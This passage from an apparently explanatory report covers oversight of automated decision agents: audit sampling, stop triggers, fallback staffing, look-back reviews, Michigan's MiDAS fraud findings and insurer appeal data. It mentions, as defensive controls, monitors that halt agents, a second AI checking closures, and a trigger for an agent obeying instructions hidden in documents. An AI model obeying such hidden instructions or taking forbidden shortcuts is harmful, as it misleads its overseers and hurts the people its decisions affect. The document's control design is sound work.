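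| Check | Cases a year | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Random closures, with more from riskier groups | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| Customers just below an alert threshold | 1,200 | 600 |
| Planted cases | 400 | 400 |
| Closures that a second AI flags | 850 | 425 |
| Full investigations of closed alerts | 100 | 500 |

The total is 3,125 hours, which is about two analysts' work and costs around $310,000. That is 8% of the $4 million the bank saves in reviews, and any estimate of the agent's savings should include it. A small bank can't scale the plan down to its size, because the number of random checks depends mostly on how rare misses are and hardly at all on how many alerts the bank has. If its agent closes 3,000 alerts a year and misses one in 800, a sample of 2,400 would cover most of the closures. The bank would do better to keep people reviewing every closure, or to pool its results with other banks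 that use the same agent in the same way.

The other two pipelines also need to have a sample of the decisions that went against people rechecked. A benefits agency should reinvestigate some debts that nobody contested, and an insurer some refusals that nobody appealed. An insurer can check approved treatments afterwards, so that no patient has to wait.

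## Stopping, correcting and making good

When a checker finds a wrongly closed alert, the bank may have to quickly restrict what the agent can do. It needs written rules for when to do this, a named person who can do it, a way to reopen closed cases, and enough trained staff to handle alerts without the agent.

### When to stop the agent

The bank should write its triggers before launch, when nobody has a decision or a budget to defend yet. The table lists rules based on the warning signs from the previous section.

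| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Closures of one alert type rise from the usual 40 to 56 in four weeks | Analysts decide that type until somebody explains the rise |
| A checker finds a miss that the agent would probably repeat | Analysts decide that type, and the bank looks for similar misses |
| The agent misses ten of 100 planted cases in a quarter | The agent only recommends closures, and analysts decide |
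| Random checks find six misses in a year | The agent only recommends closures, and analysts decide |
| The agent obeys an instruction hidden in a document, or its log fails | The agent stops completely |

At the false-alarm rates given earlier, the planted cases and random checks would together stop a healthy agent roughly one year in seven.

Software can catch some faults much sooner. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends automated monitors that watch an agent as it works, then halt it or call in a person. They are most needed when the stakes are high, the action is irreversible or the agent can freely combine tools. Such monitors can cost about as much as running the agent, and badly tuned ones send staff too many warnings. Like a second AI, they are better at catching forbidden shortcuts than mistakes in judging evidence.

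The agent's owner, or a deputy when the owner is away, should be able to suspend it without asking anyone. A second person, such as the head of independent validation, should have to confirm that the repaired agent has passed the launch tests again before it is restarted. The case system must let staff reopen thousands of alerts at once and hide the old closing notes, so that analysts don't treat those notes as signs of innocence.

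### Who does the work when the agent stops

The hypothetical bank's agent closes 80,000 alerts a year. If it stops, people have to review those alerts, which takes 40,000 hours at 30 minutes each. At 1,650 hours per analyst, the bank would need about 24 analysts on top of the six who already review escalated alerts. The extra analysts would cost $4 million a year, the same amount the agent saves on reviews, so no bank will keep them on standby.

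If the bank takes back only the 10,000 alerts from the newer payment product, it needs far fewer people, about three analysts. If the fault came with a recent update, the bank can restore the previous version. In an emergency, analysts could also give each alert a ten-minute first review. Eight people could cover all 80,000 alerts this way, but they would miss more.

Suppose the bank stops the agent completely and can recall six trained people from other work, including those who normally check the agent's closures. They can review about 380 of the 1,540 alerts that arrive each week. After four weeks, 4,600 alerts are waiting, and the six need another 12 weeks to clear them once the agent restarts. The bank can manage this if it has agreed on the order of work in advance and told its supervisor about the backlog.

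Without a fallback, a manager may well leave the agent running, because stopping it would create a visible backlog, while the cases it misses go unnoticed.

U.S. Bank made a similar choice with conventional software. From at least 2009 until 2014, it capped the number of alerts its system produced, according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018). In 2012 it had more than $340 billion in assets and only 30 investigators. Staff regularly tested activity just below the caps, and in November 2011 they concluded that half of the transactions they had reviewed over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. For the hypothetical bank, a rate of 2% was enough to question a threshold. Some U.S. Bank employees wanted to investigate more alerts, but the bank ended the tests in April 2012.

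The system also raised no new alert on an account it had flagged in the previous 90 days, however suspicious the new activity looked. A limited review of three monitoring rules found that this had suppressed about 6,900 alerts worth pursuing. FinCEN later penalised a bank official personally, noting that subordinates and regulators had warned him about the caps. A stop trigger therefore needs a budget, and the person who can stop the agent must be able to call in staff.

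### How to run a look-back review

A look-back review re-examines past decisions after somebody finds a fault. Suppose the hypothetical bank updates its agent on 1 March, and the new version misreads a common type of alert, as in the bad year described earlier. A checker finds the first miss seven weeks later. By then the agent has closed about 10,800 alerts, and the fault has caused about 135 misses.

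The bank must first establish what the fault is and when it began. It can run the wrongly closed alert through the old and new versions of the agent several times. If the old version escalates the alert and the new one closes it, the fault probably came with the update. If both close it, the bank must search further back. This requires a dated list of changes, the old instructions and access to the old model, which a vendor may have withdrawn. If the start date remains uncertain, the bank should assume an earlier one.

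Next, the bank selects the affected cases from the logs. If the agent recorded the alert type, the documents it opened and its reason for closing, a search might narrow the 10,800 closures to 900. Reading those takes 450 hours instead of 5,400. The bank should also read a random 300 of the other 9,900, in case the search was too narrow. Even if none of the 300 is affected, up to 1% of the 9,900, or 99 cases, could be.

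People then decide the selected cases again, starting with those where waiting does the most harm. At a bank, these are accounts through which suspicious money is still moving. An insurer would start with patients who still need the treatment, and a benefits agency with people who have lost their income. The agency should also suspend collection of all affected debts before it reviews any of them. Reviewers need the documents as they were at the time of the original decision, without the agent's decision. A repaired agent can help rank the cases, but it shouldn't be the only check on its earlier decisions.

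The bank files any missing suspicious activity reports as the look-back proceeds, because the 30-day filing period for each case starts when a reviewer finds reason to suspect the customer. It should also tell its supervisor about the fault, though this can be expensive. In TD Bank's case, the OCC (2024) reserved the right to impose further penalties based on the look-back's results. The risk of further penalties gives a bank a motive to search less thoroughly, which is a good reason to have outsiders do the work, as FinCEN required of TD.

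The period a look-back covers also affects how much it finds. U.S. Bank's review of its alert suppression produced 1,528 late reports on more than $318 million of suspicious activity. The review concentrated on six-month periods in 2013 and 2014, but the bank had capped alerts since at least 2009, so it had almost certainly missed more suspicious activity than the review found.

Finally, the organisation tells the people it harmed about the error and repays them. To do this, it needs payment records and current contact details. An agency should send refunds without waiting for claims, and an insurer should reprocess the bill or offer the treatment again. A bank can restore an innocent customer's account, but it may not reveal whether it filed a report.

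### MiDAS: 62,784 fraud findings reviewed again

Michigan had to run such a review for its unemployment benefits. The state launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013, partly to detect benefit fraud, including in claims up to six years old.

*Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how MiDAS, the state's automated unemployment insurance system, identified fraud. When an employer's wage records conflicted with a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who had chosen online contact had ten days to reply, and those who used paper had 14. If no reply arrived in time, the system recorded intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the claimant also wrote that the mistake was unintentional. MiDAS used fixed decision rules, none of which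 could assess intent.

The system issued its findings, usually at night, and required the claimant to repay the overpayment plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days, the system sent a demand for payment and then arranged to seize tax refunds. If that wasn't enough, the agency could take part of the person's wages.

The agency created some discrepancies itself by spreading income evenly over a quarter, much as Robodebt averaged income. CSG, a consulting firm, had recommended this method for cases where neither the employer nor the claimant supplied credible figures. But CSG had also recommended that an examiner review each decision the system proposed, and the agency skipped this review for most of the fraud findings.

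Missing data caused other errors. According to Government Technology, a landscaping worker named Robert Kester correctly told the agency that he had quit his job, but MiDAS accused him of fraud because it didn't have access to his report.

Many claimants didn't know that the agency was accusing them. According to another opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the system put questionnaires in online accounts that people had stopped using, and sometimes failed to send them at all. The form didn't warn that not responding would count as fraud. Two different notices then arrived with the same title and form number, and neither mentioned that a person with a good reason could appeal late.

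Patti Jo Cahoo stopped collecting benefits in June 2013, and the questionnaire appeared in her online account the following May. She didn't answer, and a year later the agency demanded $7,095 plus a $28,380 penalty. She learned the full amount from her credit report. Cahoo admitted deleting some of the agency's emails, but she had no claim at the time and little reason to read them.

The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, 22 months after launch, but it had evidence of problems well before then. By April 2015, more than 26,000 appeals of all kinds were waiting for a judge, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The state auditor found that judges had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed.

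The state kept collecting money after the system was switched off. It took tax refunds and wages from another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, until July 2016. In January 2017 a federal judge ordered the state to stop collecting on findings from the period until staff had reviewed and confirmed each one (Associated Press, 2017). Under the earlier formula for exposure, the harm from old errors kept growing after the agency stopped making new ones in 2015.

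The first count of MiDAS's errors came out in December 2016, more than three years after launch. The agency had reviewed 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 (93%), according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The 93% figure is the best known about MiDAS, but it covers only part of the cases.

The Michigan Talent Investment Agency published the complete results in August 2017, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*. They cover every unappealed fraud penalty from the period.

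| How the agency made the original finding | Cases | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | about 70% |

If the first 22,427 cases were all fully automated, the reversal rate among the remaining automated cases was about 74%. An early batch can therefore be misleading unless the organisation selects it at random.

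In the second row, staff who decided fraud cases used the same decision rules as the computer, so they repeated many of its mistakes. The lower reversal rate doesn't prove that they corrected the rest, because they may have received different kinds of cases.

A reversal also doesn't always mean that the person owed nothing. The agency said that in most reversed cases the claimant had been overpaid but hadn't intended fraud. Its own interim figures cast doubt on whether this was true for every group. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) gave reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the finding had rested on averaged wages, which can't show that the person worked in the weeks in question. In another 7.5%, the agency had received the deciding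 information after the original decision but hadn't acted on it.

The state agency announced refunds of $20.8 million in 2017. Only 13% of the reversals it had reported in May led to a refund. In many of the other cases, the agency had never collected the penalty, so there was nothing to refund. A letter telling Mendyk of a corrected decision in October 2016 came back as undeliverable, like several of the agency's earlier letters to her.

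A class action brought another $20 million more than ten years after the launch. The court approved the settlement in January 2024, and payments were due by the end of March, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* reports that 8,205 people were eligible and 3,206 filed claims. The state's highest court had excluded anyone whose money the state first took before 9 March 2015. The refunds and the settlement together come to almost $41 million, less than the $47 million the computer system cost.

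Claimants also sued agency supervisors. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw, 2023), a federal appeals court ruled that two supervisors were not personally liable to the four remaining claimants. The state had taken the claimants' money months or years after sending the notices, and they could have appealed in between. The court found that no earlier case had clearly established that such a procedure was unlawful. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies.

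### Appeals as a remedy and a signal

Only 4,955 of the MiDAS fraud cases ended through an appeal, about 7% of the total. An appeal can correct a wrong decision only if the person knows about the decision, understands it and has the time to fight it. The notice should give the reason and the evidence, and explain how to appeal, including after the deadline. Someone who had no part in the original decision should hear the appeal, and the agency shouldn't collect the debt while the appeal is pending.

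A successful appeal is also evidence that something went wrong. The agent's owner should receive every overturned decision and search for other decisions made for the same reason. If a judge rejects one debt because the agency averaged the wages, the agency has enough information to find the other debts it calculated that way.

The success rate of appeals is much less useful as a measure of overall accuracy, as US health insurance illustrates. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports the newest figures, which show that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of non-urgent requests for treatment approval in 2025 and that 67% of the appealed denials were overturned. Insurers didn't have to publish how many denials people appealed.

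KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. The drop to 67% in 2025 doesn't show a trend, because the 2025 figures cover fewer insurers and only non-urgent requests.

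About 9% of all denials in 2024 were overturned on appeal. The data don't show how many of the other denials were wrong. Two insurers that each denied 1,000 requests could have the same appeal figures but different numbers of wrong denials, even if every appeal were decided correctly.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 130 | 800 |
| Wrong denials that people appeal | 93 | 93 |
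| Correct denials that people appeal | 22 | 22 |
| Success rate of appeals | 81% | 81% |
| Wrong denials that nobody appeals | 37 | 707 |

At insurer A, most patients with a good case appeal. At insurer B, hardly anyone does, whether the denial was right or wrong.

Similarly high success rates on appeal can accompany very different error rates among the decisions later reviewed. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, estimates that 13% of denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, based on a random sample of 250 denials from one week in June 2019. More than 80% of appeals succeeded that year. In Michigan, 92% of appealed fraud findings did not stand, and the agency later reversed about 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed. The two reviews used different standards,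 but that can hardly account for such a large gap.

An overturned denial can also mean that the doctor left a document out of the first request, so the insurer may have judged the original file correctly. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and the inspector general has suggested that this may make insurers look harder at the first appeal. Appeals succeed less often in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes (47%) and in the federal insurance marketplace (43%), which have no such automatic review.

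Appeals are more useful for deciding where to look for errors. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. People appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those, or at least 17% of all denials. For denials by one contractor, naviHealth, the reversal rate on appeal was 97%. An insurer with such figures should have clinicians re-examine a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed, and stop its agent from recommending that kind of denial until the review is finished.

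Banks get no such signal from their suspicious activity reports, because customers can't contest a report they don't know about. At most, a complaint about a closed account may expose a false alarm.
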